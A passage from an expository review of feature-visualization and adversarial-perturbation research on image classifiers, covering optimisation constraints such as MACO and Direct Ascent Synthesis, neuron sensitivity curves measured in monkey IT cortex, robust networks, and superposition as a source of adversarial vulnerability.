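Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, obtained class-like shapes from standard networks while keeping a norm bound. An ordinary attack fits a perturbation to one photograph and can exploit whatever is peculiar to that photograph. They looked instead for a single perturbation *d* that would push a whole collection of photographs into the same class:

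maximise the average over images *x* of P(target class | *x* + *d*) subject to ‖*d*‖₂ ≤ 10

Their main examples use VGG-16, a convolutional ImageNet classifier. For each perturbation they picked one "seed" image and 256 random ImageNet photographs, which in these examples excluded the target class. The search then ran as follows.

1. Draw 31 of the photographs and add the seed.
2. Add the current perturbation to all 32 images and clip their pixels to between 0 and 1.
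3. Average the gradients towards the target class, giving the seed as much weight as the other 31 images together.
4. Smooth the result with running averages of earlier gradients, as Adam does.
5. Try the step in both directions and keep the one that gives the higher average probability.
6. Shrink the perturbation back to a length of 10 if it is too long.
7. Repeat until the average probability of the target reaches 0.8.

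In a 224-by-224 image, a perturbation of length 10 changes a typical value by fewer than seven brightness steps. When the researchers amplified the perturbations for display, the pictures contained shapes that people could connect with the target class, such as nails. A perturbation from a standard network can therefore be small and still form a readable pattern.

Averaging probably explains much of this. Suppose each photograph's gradient consists of a pattern shared by all the photographs plus an independent part. Averaging over *N* photographs keeps the shared pattern and shrinks the independent parts by a factor of √*N*, which is 16 for 256 photographs. But the seed's own part keeps half its strength, and different seeds did give different pictures for the same class. Fort's multi-attacks had no shared class pattern, because each image had its own target.

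Jalwana and colleagues state that the patterns emerge without any prior on the perturbation, the photographs or the model. That is hard to accept for the final pictures, because the procedure has a further stage, called refinement. They feed the perturbation into the network's convolutional layers and average the output channels into one coarse map, which an automatic threshold divides into strong and weak regions. They then multiply the perturbation by 5 in the strong regions and set it to zero elsewhere. The search resumes, with another refinement every 50 iterations up to 300. Later projections restore the bound of 10, so refinement in effect moves the allowed length from the weak regions to the strong ones.

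The mask comes from the network under study, so refinement brings in no outside model. But refinement is still an image prior by the definition used here, because it favours a few compact shapes on an empty background, as people expect in a picture of an object, and removes the faint texture that usually fills the frame. That texture may have helped to change the label, so removing it can hide part of what the network responds to.

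But refinement can't be the only source of the shapes, because a sequence of pictures for the class "nail" shows them emerging during the first stage, before any masking. The photographs also didn't contain the target class, so the shapes had to come from the network's weights.

For standard networks, the evidence is almost entirely selected pictures. The researchers show two classes each for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2, and say they mainly present VGG-16 because its patterns are clearer. They chose the 0.8 threshold by looking at how clear the final patterns were. They also report that other networks classified the perturbations as the intended class with high confidence, but give no figures. Their conclusion that the result "drastically weakens" the case for a mismatch between networks and human perception goes too far. The gradients of a standard network contain recognisable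 class shapes, but the pictures do not measure how much the network relies on those shapes compared with the texture that averaging and masking removed.

### Adding up coarse and fine versions of the image

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, dropped the norm bound and changed how the optimiser represents the image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had already built perturbations from several resolutions, and here the whole picture is such a sum:

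image = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ resize(*P*ᵣ) )

Each *P*ᵣ is a colour image of *r* by *r* pixels, with *r* ranging from 1 to 224. The software enlarges all the images to full size and adds them up. The tanh function maps any number into the range between −1 and 1, so every pixel stays valid without clipping.

The networks were versions of CLIP, which turns images and texts into lists of 512 numbers called embeddings. The optimiser raised the similarity between the image's embedding and that of a description such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". It took 100 plain gradient steps on all the resolutions at once. At each step it made 32 copies of the image, shifted them by up to 56 pixels in each direction, added random noise, and averaged the gradients from three CLIP models. The results were recognisable volcanoes, townscapes and flags.

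This search favours coarse structure because each value in a coarse picture affects many pixels. Suppose the gradient is the same at every pixel, so that following it brightens the whole image evenly. The single value in a colour channel of the 1-by-1 picture affects all 50,176 pixels, so its derivative is 50,176 times that of one pixel in the full-size picture. A step through the 1-by-1 picture therefore brightens the image 50,176 times as much as a step through the full-size one. The coarse pictures don't amplify a fine checkerboard, because its light and dark squares cancel in them.

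The full-size picture can still represent any static, so the sum works more like a preconditioner than a penalty. Its effect may depend on the run ending after 100 steps, before the fine patterns catch up. Fort and Whitaker do not report what happens in much longer runs, and they say they lack a complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial patterns so well.

Their ablation, an experiment that leaves out parts of a method, consists of three pictures:

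| Search | Result, as Fort and Whitaker describe it |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Adversarial patterns |
| Raw pixels, with shifts, noise and three models | Some structure, but not coherent |
| The same, with the sum of resolutions | A natural, interpretable image |

The order is plausible, and the top row fills a gap in the older experiments by showing that unconstrained optimisation gives noise-like patterns on CLIP too. But the middle row adds the transformations and the extra models at the same time, and no picture shows the sum of resolutions alone. Fort and Whitaker call the shifts and noise crucial, but report that using three models improves the result only marginally and that one is enough.

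The only measurement of the images is their power spectrum, which shows how much of an image's contrast lies at each spatial frequency. In natural photographs, power falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency, and the generated images do the same. This is weak evidence of quality, because the method favours coarse patterns by design and meaningless cloudy noise can have the same spectrum. There is no FID score, test with another network or study of viewers, so the claim of high image quality rests on the examples.

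For some of the examples, the optimiser also used extra text. It moved the image away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tended to write the description into the picture, and away from "multiple exposure". It moved the image towards phrases such as "volumetric lighting". The lettering is arguably one of the more informative results for anyone studying CLIP, and moving away from "Optical Character Recognition" removes it. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that quality varies between runs and descriptions. Some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason.

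### Fixing the strength of every frequency

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that preconditioning was too weak for newer networks. When they applied the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* to a vision transformer, the images had far more high-frequency content than photographs. They did not see this with older networks such as VGG.

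Their remedy, called MACO, fixes the amount of each frequency outright. Every wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. MACO sets all the magnitudes to their average over a large set of natural photographs and lets the optimiser change only the phases:

image = inverse Fourier transform of *r* · exp(*i*φ), with *r* fixed and φ free

Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the image's L2 norm, apart from any pixel clipping. Erhan and colleagues had fixed the norm of the whole image in 2009, whereas MACO fixes the magnitude at each frequency. This rules out static with more fine detail than natural images have, but it still allows meaningless texture, since random phases with natural magnitudes look like clouds. At each of 256 steps, MACO also adds random noise and enlarges random crops that cover about a quarter of the image.

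Fel and colleagues compared MACO with two other searches, one in the Fourier representation and one in raw pixels, both using the same ten transformations. They made 500 class images per network and measured their FID and plausibility score, which is how far an image's activations lie from those of real photographs of the class. Lower is better for both. On a vision transformer, MACO had a plausibility score of 1,097 and an FID of 242, compared with 1,817 and 258 for the Fourier search and 1,920 and 269 for raw pixels. Six other classifiers recognised 82 to 97 per cent of the MACO images made with a ResNetV2 network, compared with 20 to 64 per cent of the Fourier images.

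The gap between the Fourier and raw-pixel searches is small in these results, and on one network raw pixels had a slightly better FID. When both searches used the same transformations, the choice of representation apparently mattered less than earlier pictures had suggested.

An ablation on FlexiViT, another vision transformer, provides the most useful numerical evidence on the role of the search. Its results also include how high the class score rose.

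| Search | Plausibility | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO without crops or noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

(The rows for MACO leave out a transparency mask that fades unimportant areas for display. The plausibility figures are not comparable with those in the main benchmark, where MACO scored 1,473 on the same network.)

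As the constraints were removed, the images became less like photographs and the class score rose. Without crops or noise, the MACO images did slightly better than the corresponding Fourier images on plausibility and slightly worse on FID. So fixing the magnitudes helped little by itself, and most of the benefit appeared only when it was combined with the random crops and noise.

Fel and colleagues also asked 174 people which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would activate a class neuron more. Seeing unmasked MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with seeing no images, while the Fourier images made no significant difference. Viewers could therefore use the MACO images, but for a class neuron it may be enough to recognise a peacock and choose the version in which it is still visible. Fel and colleagues warn that realistic images do not necessarily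 explain a network. An image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature, and it would then score worse on their measures.

### Starting from a photograph and staying close in the network's terms

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a natural photograph *x*₀ and exaggerates whatever a chosen neuron or class responds to in it. In simplified form, the optimiser maximises

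*f*(*x*) − λ ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*₀)‖

where *h* is the list of activations in an early layer. Both images go through the same random crops and noise at each step. The method thus replaces the usual limit on the change in pixels with a penalty on the change in activations.

A penalty on pixel distance leaves faint patterns all over the image, since many tiny changes add little to the penalty. Early layers respond strongly to faint edges, so a penalty on their activations discourages such patterns and confines the changes to the relevant parts of the object. The distortions return when the penalty is on a late layer. If λ is too large, the photograph hardly changes, and if it is close to zero, new objects appear everywhere. The useful values depended much more on the network than on the photograph.

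One comparison in the paper changes only how the optimiser represents the image. On InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), raw pixels gave adversarial noise even with this penalty, while the Fourier and MACO versions gave meaningful changes. The MACO version was slightly noisier and had less contrast, and the paper recommends the Fourier version for most uses. These results conflict somewhat with the benchmark by Fel and colleagues, where representation made little difference. The two studies used different networks, starting images and objectives, and the paper's comparison rests on a few pictures, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

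The paper also tests whether the constraint itself produces the image, by randomising the weights of more and more of the network's layers and repeating the procedure on a photograph of a junco, a small bird. With the trained network, the changes matched the chosen bird species. As more layers were randomised, the changes suggested seemingly unrelated things, and eventually the photograph stopped changing. If the Fourier representation and the crops had produced the birds' features, those features would still have appeared with the randomised layers.

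To check whether the network processes accentuated images normally, the paper correlated their activations at each layer with those of real photographs of the same class. For 1,751 photographs from 50 classes, the accentuated images correlated better with the real photographs than the real photographs did with each other, while conventional visualisations correlated poorly. The design explains some of this, because the method started with correctly classified photographs of the class, penalised departures from their activations and optimised the images towards the label they already had.

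Readable changes can still mislead. When the target class was very unlike the photograph by the network's own measure, the method drew features of a school bus on an iguana, although the network had detected nothing like a bus there. The paper therefore adds a separate map of where the neuron responded and hides changes outside those areas. In a test with nearly 300 people, viewers' predictions of which of two images would activate a neuron were correct 58.4 per cent of the time with accentuated images, 55.9 per cent with the dataset's most activating photographs and 50.3 per cent with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage, but its table gives standard errors of about 5 points, so the lead over photographs is at best small.

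### Later methods and the return to real images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, tested the Fourier method and MACO again on five ImageNet networks. The networks often did not assign the images to the class whose score the optimiser had raised. ResNet50 assigned only 21 per cent of the Fourier images and 29 per cent of the MACO images to the intended class. This can happen because raising one class score can raise another even more. The recognition rates were much lower than those Fel and colleagues reported, although the two teams used different versions of ResNet and different image sizes.

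VITAL gives up on maximising activation. It takes real photographs of the class, or real image patches that activate a neuron, and records how strongly each channel responds across them. The optimiser then builds an image whose channels have a similar spread of responses. A pattern that repeats across the whole frame would produce too many high values, so the method discourages it unless the photographs repeat it too. A further weighting by relevance to the target neuron is meant to keep out background such as grass. Görgün and colleagues asked a CLIP model to name the class in each image:

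| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

In a study with 58 people, viewers also rated the VITAL images higher and described them more accurately. The images are clearly better as pictures, but they are weaker evidence of what a network responds to most strongly, because the target comes from photographs of the class. An image that must reproduce the statistics of real dogs will probably look like a dog even if the network depends mostly on some faint texture. VITAL is therefore close to the dataset end of the range and shares its risk of misleading correlations.

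Work outside these benchmarks still relies on the older constraints, even for sparse autoencoder features and diffusion models. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) reports that plain maximisation gives high-frequency artefacts and no consistent global structure. It combines Fourier weighting with pixel noise that fades over 2,048 steps, so that large shapes, which withstand noise better, stabilise first. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) also uses a Fourier representation and suggests, as Olah and his co-authors did, that it may change which maximum the search reaches. *SALVE* (2025) visualises features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations with only a few features active at a time. It still needs total variation, an L2 penalty and random transformations. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which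 studies diffusion models, uses four constraints against high-frequency noise.

### How much of the noise comes from the search

The same network can produce either static or a recognisable object, depending on how the optimiser searches, so the search method accounts for much of the static. The network also matters, because the same unconstrained search produces recognisable images on robust networks. Static seems to require both a network that responds to fine patterns and a search method that lets them build up.

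The rising class scores in the MACO ablation point the same way. Some rise is inevitable, since removing a constraint can't lower the best achievable score. But the score more than doubled for MACO and nearly quadrupled for the Fourier search, so the less natural images do excite the network more. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for single neurons. With large random shifts, the finished image did not reliably activate the neuron at the centre strongly, so the researchers reduced the shifts or left them out in earlier layers and accepted less interpretable images. Constrained images show what the network responds to within the constraint, so anyone studying its weaknesses also needs unconstrained images.

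Whether a readable image reflects the network or the constraint depends largely on what information the constraint contains. A table of average frequencies has no information about peacocks, because it is the same for every class. A sum of resolutions has none either, and neither does a collection of photographs that excludes the target class. If a search under one of these constraints produces a peacock, the peacock's features must come from the network, though the smoothness and the natural balance of coarse and fine detail may come from the constraint. If the constraint uses photographs of peacocks, or a generator trained on them, the features could come from either source, and the image alone can't show which.

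The experiments don't show whether the optimiser would eventually produce noise if it ran for more steps. One could test this by taking a finished image from Direct Ascent Synthesis and continuing with raw pixel steps, or by running the original method for 10,000 steps instead of 100. If static gradually covered the volcano, the readable picture would be an intermediate stage before the noise. If the volcano remained, the constraint would have led the optimiser to a different, stable solution.

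## Measuring and picturing the sensitivity of single neurons

When the optimisation loop raises a single neuron's activation, the resulting picture shows which pattern the neuron responds to, but not how little of that pattern is enough. One neuron may reach a huge activation after an invisible change, while another hardly responds until the photograph is unrecognisable, yet their pictures can look equally striking. Researchers therefore have to measure sensitivity as well as picture it to tell such neurons apart.

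### The sensitivity curve

Let *h*(*x*) be a neuron's activation for image *x*, and let σ be the standard deviation of that activation over many natural images. The neuron's sensitivity at perturbation size ε is

*s*(ε) = average over images *x* of [ max over ‖*d*‖₂ ≤ ε of |*h*(*x* + *d*) − *h*(*x*)| ] / σ

Plotting *s* against ε gives the sensitivity curve. Where *s* is 1, perturbations of size ε can change the neuron's activation by one standard deviation, about as far as an ordinary photograph moves it from its average.

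Dividing by σ is necessary because activations have no natural unit. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but makes the neuron's raw changes in activation ten times larger. Its spread over natural images also becomes ten times larger, so *s* stays the same. The neuron's highest activation on any natural image could replace σ, but it depends on one image and tends to rise as the set of images grows.

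For small perturbations, the best direction is the neuron's gradient, which is its row of the layer's Jacobian. The curve therefore starts as a straight line whose slope is the average length of the gradient divided by σ. For larger perturbations, the gradient changes, so researchers have to run a separate bounded attack at each size.

An unbounded run gives a direction and an end point, and the curve gives the rate at which the activation changes. For example, two hypothetical neurons, A and B, could both be linear functions of a 224-by-224 image. For both, σ is 1, the activation on the starting image is 0, and the highest activation on any natural photograph is 5.

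| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 10 | 0.25 |
| Sensitivity at an L2 distance of 1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| L2 distance at which it passes its natural maximum | 0.5 | 20 |
| Typical change per value at that distance | 0.3 brightness steps | 13 brightness steps |

If a run moves the image a distance of 40 for each neuron, and pixel clipping has no effect, A ends with an activation of 400 and B with 10. After rescaling for display, the two patterns have the same contrast, even though A needs a pattern only 1/40 as strong as B's to reach the same activation.

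Anyone making an unbounded image can get a rough curve without further optimisation by saving the activation and the distance from the starting image at every step. This curve is a lower bound on the true one, because a run heading for a distant maximum may not pass through the best image at each distance. If a neuron behind a ReLU is off for the starting image, its gradient is zero and the image never changes, so the optimiser should raise the value before the ReLU or start from another image.

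### Recordings from a monkey's brain

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, measured sensitivity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of one monkey, using two implanted grids of 99 electrodes. IT is the last stage of the visual pathway that primates use to recognise objects. The main comparison covers 21 recording sites. An electrode can pick up several neighbouring neurons at once, so a site may not correspond to a single neuron.

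An attack needs a gradient, which a brain does not provide, so the researchers trained a network to stand in for the 21 sites and improved it every day.

1. They took a robust ResNet-50, trained with an L2 bound of 2, and connected one of its later layers to 21 outputs, one per site, with random weights.
2. For each site, they used projected gradient descent to find perturbations of ImageNet photographs that the stand-in predicted would raise or lower the site's firing, and kept whichever had the larger predicted effect.
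3. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed photographs in shuffled order, each for a tenth of a second, and counted the electrical spikes at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.
4. They retrained the whole stand-in network on that day's recordings.
5. They repeated the process with new photographs, for six days in all.

The L2 bounds ran from 1 to 10. In a 224-by-224 image, they allow a typical change of 0.7 to 6.6 brightness steps per value. Changing a single pixel from black to white produces a distance of 1.73. In an online test, 50 people saw pairs of images for a tenth of a second each and judged whether they were identical. At a bound of 1, they were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

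Daily retraining increased the measured change in firing at a bound of 1 by a factor of 2.7 between the second day and the sixth. Random noise and blending towards a photograph of another class had much smaller effects, which probably explains why neuroscientists had underestimated how sensitive these neurons are. A photograph and its perturbed version were shown 25 minutes apart on average, so the change in firing is unlikely to come from the neurons getting used to the picture.

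Guo and colleagues compared the last day's curve with curves for artificial neurons in the layer just before the class scores. They attacked each neuron from 100 random starts with 250 steps each, and kept the best result. In a standard ResNet-50, the perturbations moved neurons by more than ten times σ on average. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive. But the neurons of two robust networks, a ResNet-50 and a wider version trained with an L2 bound of 3, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

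The values for the monkey are lower bounds, for two reasons. The researchers used exact gradients to attack the artificial neurons, but could attack the monkey's neural sites only through an imperfect model of them. They also averaged cautiously. Spike counts are noisy, so the absolute difference between two recordings is above zero even when the perturbation does nothing. To avoid counting this noise as an effect, they used the previous day's model to predict whether each perturbation would raise or lower the firing, and counted a change in the opposite direction as negative.

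Because the measured sensitivity of the IT sites is a lower bound, a better attack could only make them look more sensitive. That would strengthen the finding that they are at least as sensitive as robust artificial neurons, but it might shrink the tenfold gap between IT sites and standard neurons. Both findings depend on 21 sites in one animal and on the assumption that the layer before the class scores is the right counterpart to IT.

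The curve rose between bounds of 1 and 10 at every site, so the rise in the average is not due to a few unusual sites. At three sites, the researchers also recorded ten repeats of each of 100 photographs. Most of these photographs gave a rising curve when analyzed individually, which suggests that sensitive directions exist near almost any image.

### A category preference that a faint change reverses

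Neuroscientists have long described IT neurons by the kinds of object they respond to, such as faces or hands. At each of 17 sites, Guo and colleagues identified the ImageNet categories that produced the strongest and weakest responses, then perturbed photographs from the weakest category to raise the firing rate. At one site, where the weakest category was dogs, a bound of 2.5 was enough to raise the response to a dog to that of the preferred category. The average bound needed across sites was 4.0. At a bound of 10, the perturbed photographs produced 310 spikes a second on average, compared with 216 for the preferred categories.

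These very strong stimuli usually did not look like the preferred category. An accurate list of the photographs that most excite a neuron can therefore fail to predict how it responds to a small, well-chosen change. The same applies to artificial neurons that researchers name after their top photographs.

It remains unclear how monkeys recognise objects so reliably with neurons like these. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain corrects the errors, either by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage of processing. Recordings from single sites can't show which explanation is right.

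### Prediction is not control

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) later used the same kind of perturbation to compare models that predict brain-scan responses to photographs. The models covered three areas of human visual cortex, which respond most strongly to faces, bodies and places respectively. Each model consisted of a pretrained network and a linear layer fitted to scans of four people. The 14 ordinary networks predicted the scans almost equally well, but their sensitivity curves differed much more, and all of them rose steeply even at a bound of 1. Models built on robust networks had much flatter curves.

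The researchers also applied perturbations made for one model to others. Those from standard models generally failed to transfer between architectures, so each model's most sensitive direction was largely specific to that model. Nobody in the study viewed the perturbed images in a scanner, so the results are measurements of models and not of brains. But they show that a good fit to natural photographs is little help in predicting the directions an optimiser will find.

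Recordings from monkeys support this. Prince (2025) introduced a stricter test called parametric control, in which a model must produce images that set a recording site's firing to planned levels. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* applied the test to a standard and a robust ResNet-50 that predicted IT responses to photographs almost equally well. The researchers made the images with feature accentuation, which exaggerates a chosen feature in a photograph, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The robust network's images changed the firing precisely as planned, following the planned levels far more closely than the standard network's images did. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) reports a similar advantage for robust ResNets and vision transformers. For some channels, the correlation between planned and measured responses exceeded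 0.8. The robust networks' images looked more like shapes, while other models' images looked more like textures.

According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, models that fail at control tend to add fine, high-frequency patterns to which the neurons respond less. Some of these models can still predict which images from other models will control the neurons. This makes sense if the models' errors lie in directions along which photographs rarely vary. A model can correctly predict the response to every image it did not generate and still have a gradient that points mostly towards high-frequency noise.

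These results come from conference abstracts that give few details, and the images were made with image priors. Still, the results suggest that when a standard network's picture of a neuron looks like static, the static is specific to that network, and a brain modeled with the same network responds weakly to it. This specificity is not a defect if the goal is to understand the network itself.

### Maximising single neurons in robust networks

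Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, ran the loop on individual neurons without an image prior. They used the layer just before the class scores in standard and robust ResNet-50 networks, and trained the robust ones with an L2 bound of 3. Guo and colleagues' measurements include the same layer of a robust ResNet-50 trained with the same bound, so the two studies together give pictures and rates for much the same kind of neuron.

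The optimiser took 200 steps of length 1, so the nominal bound of 1,000 could never take effect. The researchers started from both random noise and photographs, using the same settings for each.

For the robust network, each neuron's optimised images showed much the same recognisable pattern whatever the starting image. In the examples the researchers show, including two neurons chosen at random, that pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most. The standard network's neurons were just as easy to activate, but their optimised images looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting photograph. A neuron like the invented neuron A would behave this way, because it reaches a very high activation before the photograph visibly changes.

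Image priors did not help much at this layer. Engstrom and colleagues added random shifts and rotations for VGG16, which had given them the best pictures of any standard network, but its neurons still did not show clear concepts. They note that *Feature Visualization* had reached the same conclusion about the corresponding layer of GoogLeNet, even with stronger constraints. A standard network can therefore give recognisable pictures of classes while the neurons that feed the class scores remain hard to interpret, possibly because each score combines many neurons and the combination has a clearer meaning than the individual neurons.

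Another experiment in the paper works like a sensitivity curve for the whole layer. Under a series of L2 bounds, the researchers altered one photograph to bring the layer's activations as close as possible to those for a second photograph. The standard network's activations matched closely after a small change, but the robust network's did not match until the bound was much larger than the one used in training. At that point the altered photograph had taken on visible features of the second.

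They also used single neurons to edit photographs. The optimiser raised a chosen neuron's activation until it exceeded that of every other neuron in the layer. This added stripes or red limbs while keeping the original scene. The stopping rule compares raw activations, so it depends on the neurons having similar scales.

The evidence for readable neurons consists of pictures, some of neurons chosen at random and others of neurons the researchers selected. The paper does not report how many of the layer's neurons had a recognisable pattern. The robust ImageNet network was also less accurate on unaltered photographs, at 57.9 per cent compared with 76.1 per cent for the standard one.

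### Neurons, directions and superposition

Some neurons would give confusing pictures even with a perfect optimiser, because they respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* shows a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cat faces, fox faces and the bodies of cars, and concludes that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

The alternative is to study directions. If a layer has *n* neurons, its activations for an image form a vector *h* in *n*-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and a weighted combination of neurons is a direction that may lie between the axes. The optimisation loop can raise the activation along any direction *v*, just as it does for a single neuron, by maximising *v* · *h*. When Olah and his co-authors added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. They found that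 random directions also often gave interpretable images, though at a lower rate than single neurons, and said they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions.

Superposition is one explanation for mixed neurons. A network may need more features than it has neurons, and it can store them as overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features at 120 degrees to each other:

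- *v*₁ = (1, 0)
- *v*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- *v*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Later layers measure the strength of a feature by projecting the activations onto its direction. Each of these directions has a projection of −0.5 onto each of the other two, so raising one feature by 1 lowers the measured strength of the other two by 0.5 each. Researchers call this interference. Natural images usually contain few features at a time, which keeps the interference small, but an optimiser can combine features in ways that natural images never do.

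Interference gives the optimiser more than one way to raise a feature's reading. The reading for feature 1 is *a*₁ − 0.5*a*₂ − 0.5*a*₃, where each *a* is the amount of a feature in the image. The optimiser can raise this reading by 1 if it adds one unit of feature 1 or removes one unit each of features 2 and 3. If the starting photograph contains features 2 and 3, part of the perturbation will be a pattern that erases them, and a viewer could easily mistake that pattern for a feature the neuron detects.

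How the directions line up with the neurons also matters. In the arrangement above, the first neuron points along feature 1, so feature 1 is the only feature that raises it when added. If all three directions turn by 60 degrees, they become (0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.87). The angles between the features stay the same, and so does the interference. But now features 1 and 3 both raise the first neuron by 0.5, and its picture will contain both patterns. If feature 1 were cats and feature 3 were cars, the neuron would respond to both, even though the layer stores them as separate features.

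### Do attacks exploit the overlap?

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) tests whether ordinary attacks use this interference. It starts with a toy model in which the correct answer is always known. The input has a separate group of numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into *m* hidden neurons and computes *k* class scores from them. When *k* is greater than *m*, the class directions have to overlap.

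Let *W* be the matrix that turns the input into hidden activations, and let *w*ⱼ and *w*ₖ be the directions from which the network reads classes *j* and *k*. The perturbation of a given L2 length that most raises the score of *k* relative to *j* is proportional to

*W*ᵀ(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ)

An attack therefore changes the input for every class whose direction overlaps with *w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ, including classes unrelated to either. Suppose there are three classes at 120 degrees, with one input for each. Raising class 2 at the expense of class 1 changes the inputs for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1.5, 1.5 and 0. Targeting only the score of class 2 changes them in the proportions −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so a picture of that single score would include a negative trace of class 3 that is absent from a picture of the difference.

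Projected gradient descent found attacks that closely matched the formula. The cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 hidden neurons and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 neurons, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions give about 0. This agreement is expected in a linear network, because the formula is the gradient of the score difference and the attack follows that gradient.

Changing the amount of superposition gives better evidence. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the network changed its answer while the correct class stayed the same. With as many hidden neurons as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two hidden neurons, the network classified 98.7 per cent of attacked inputs correctly for two classes but only 11.1 per cent for eight. With five hidden neurons, accuracy fell from 92.0 per cent for five classes to 33.5 per cent for 20.

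The toy model also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features at different angles, and only 5 per cent of attacks on one network worked on another. When the researchers correlated the inputs in a way that favoured one arrangement, 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

To test the idea on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the layer had between 2 and 10 neurons. For each successful attack, they measured how much each class's direction overlapped with the direction from the true class to the wrong one. They compared these overlaps with the perturbation's effect on each class score, estimated from the pixel gradients. They left out the true class and the wrong one, because their values would agree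 automatically. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted.

| Neurons in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between the two lists | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
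| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

(Overlap is the average size of the cosine similarity between class directions. The attacks had an L-infinity bound of 2/255.)

The correlation was highest where the classes overlapped most, and the same trend held with two other architectures and three other datasets. Strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, had a similar effect in transformers without a narrow layer, because it confined the activations to fewer dimensions. As the number of effective dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

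However, part of the correlation probably follows from the geometry. With only two neurons before the class scores, every perturbation can only move the activations within a plane, and a successful attack must move them at least partly towards the wrong class. The effects on the other classes therefore cannot differ much from the overlaps.

### Why superposition cannot be the whole explanation

The last column of the table is a problem for a stronger version of the theory. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 neurons removed most of the overlap between classes, but accuracy under attack hardly improved, and as a share of the images the network originally classified correctly, it fell from about 20 to 15 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the vulnerability does not come from reduced capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images improved with the wider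 layer. But the figures also show that overlap at this layer is not what makes the network easy to attack. Features could still overlap in earlier layers, where the experiment did not measure overlap.

Some models are fragile without superposition. The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues easily fooled has no hidden neurons for features to share, and Nakkiran's classifier for black and white images became fragile by memorising wrong labels.

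The paper's experiments show that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but the researchers state that it is not necessary. They expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change, which will only sometimes be superposition.

How features are arranged may matter more than how many there are to someone looking at an unbounded image. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. If classes 1 and 2 lie along the two axes and class 3 lies halfway between them, an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the input for class 3 unchanged. If class 3 instead points 45 degrees below the first axis, the same attack strongly reduces that input. Both networks store three features in two neurons, so counting neurons and features wouldn't reveal which patterns will appear together in the picture.

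### Searching for features with a sparse autoencoder

In the narrow layer, the class directions are known because they are the weights of the class scores. In other layers, researchers have to find the feature directions, and a common tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that *SALVE* used. It turns each list of a layer's activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations as a sum of feature directions:

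*h* ≈ *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*v*ₘ

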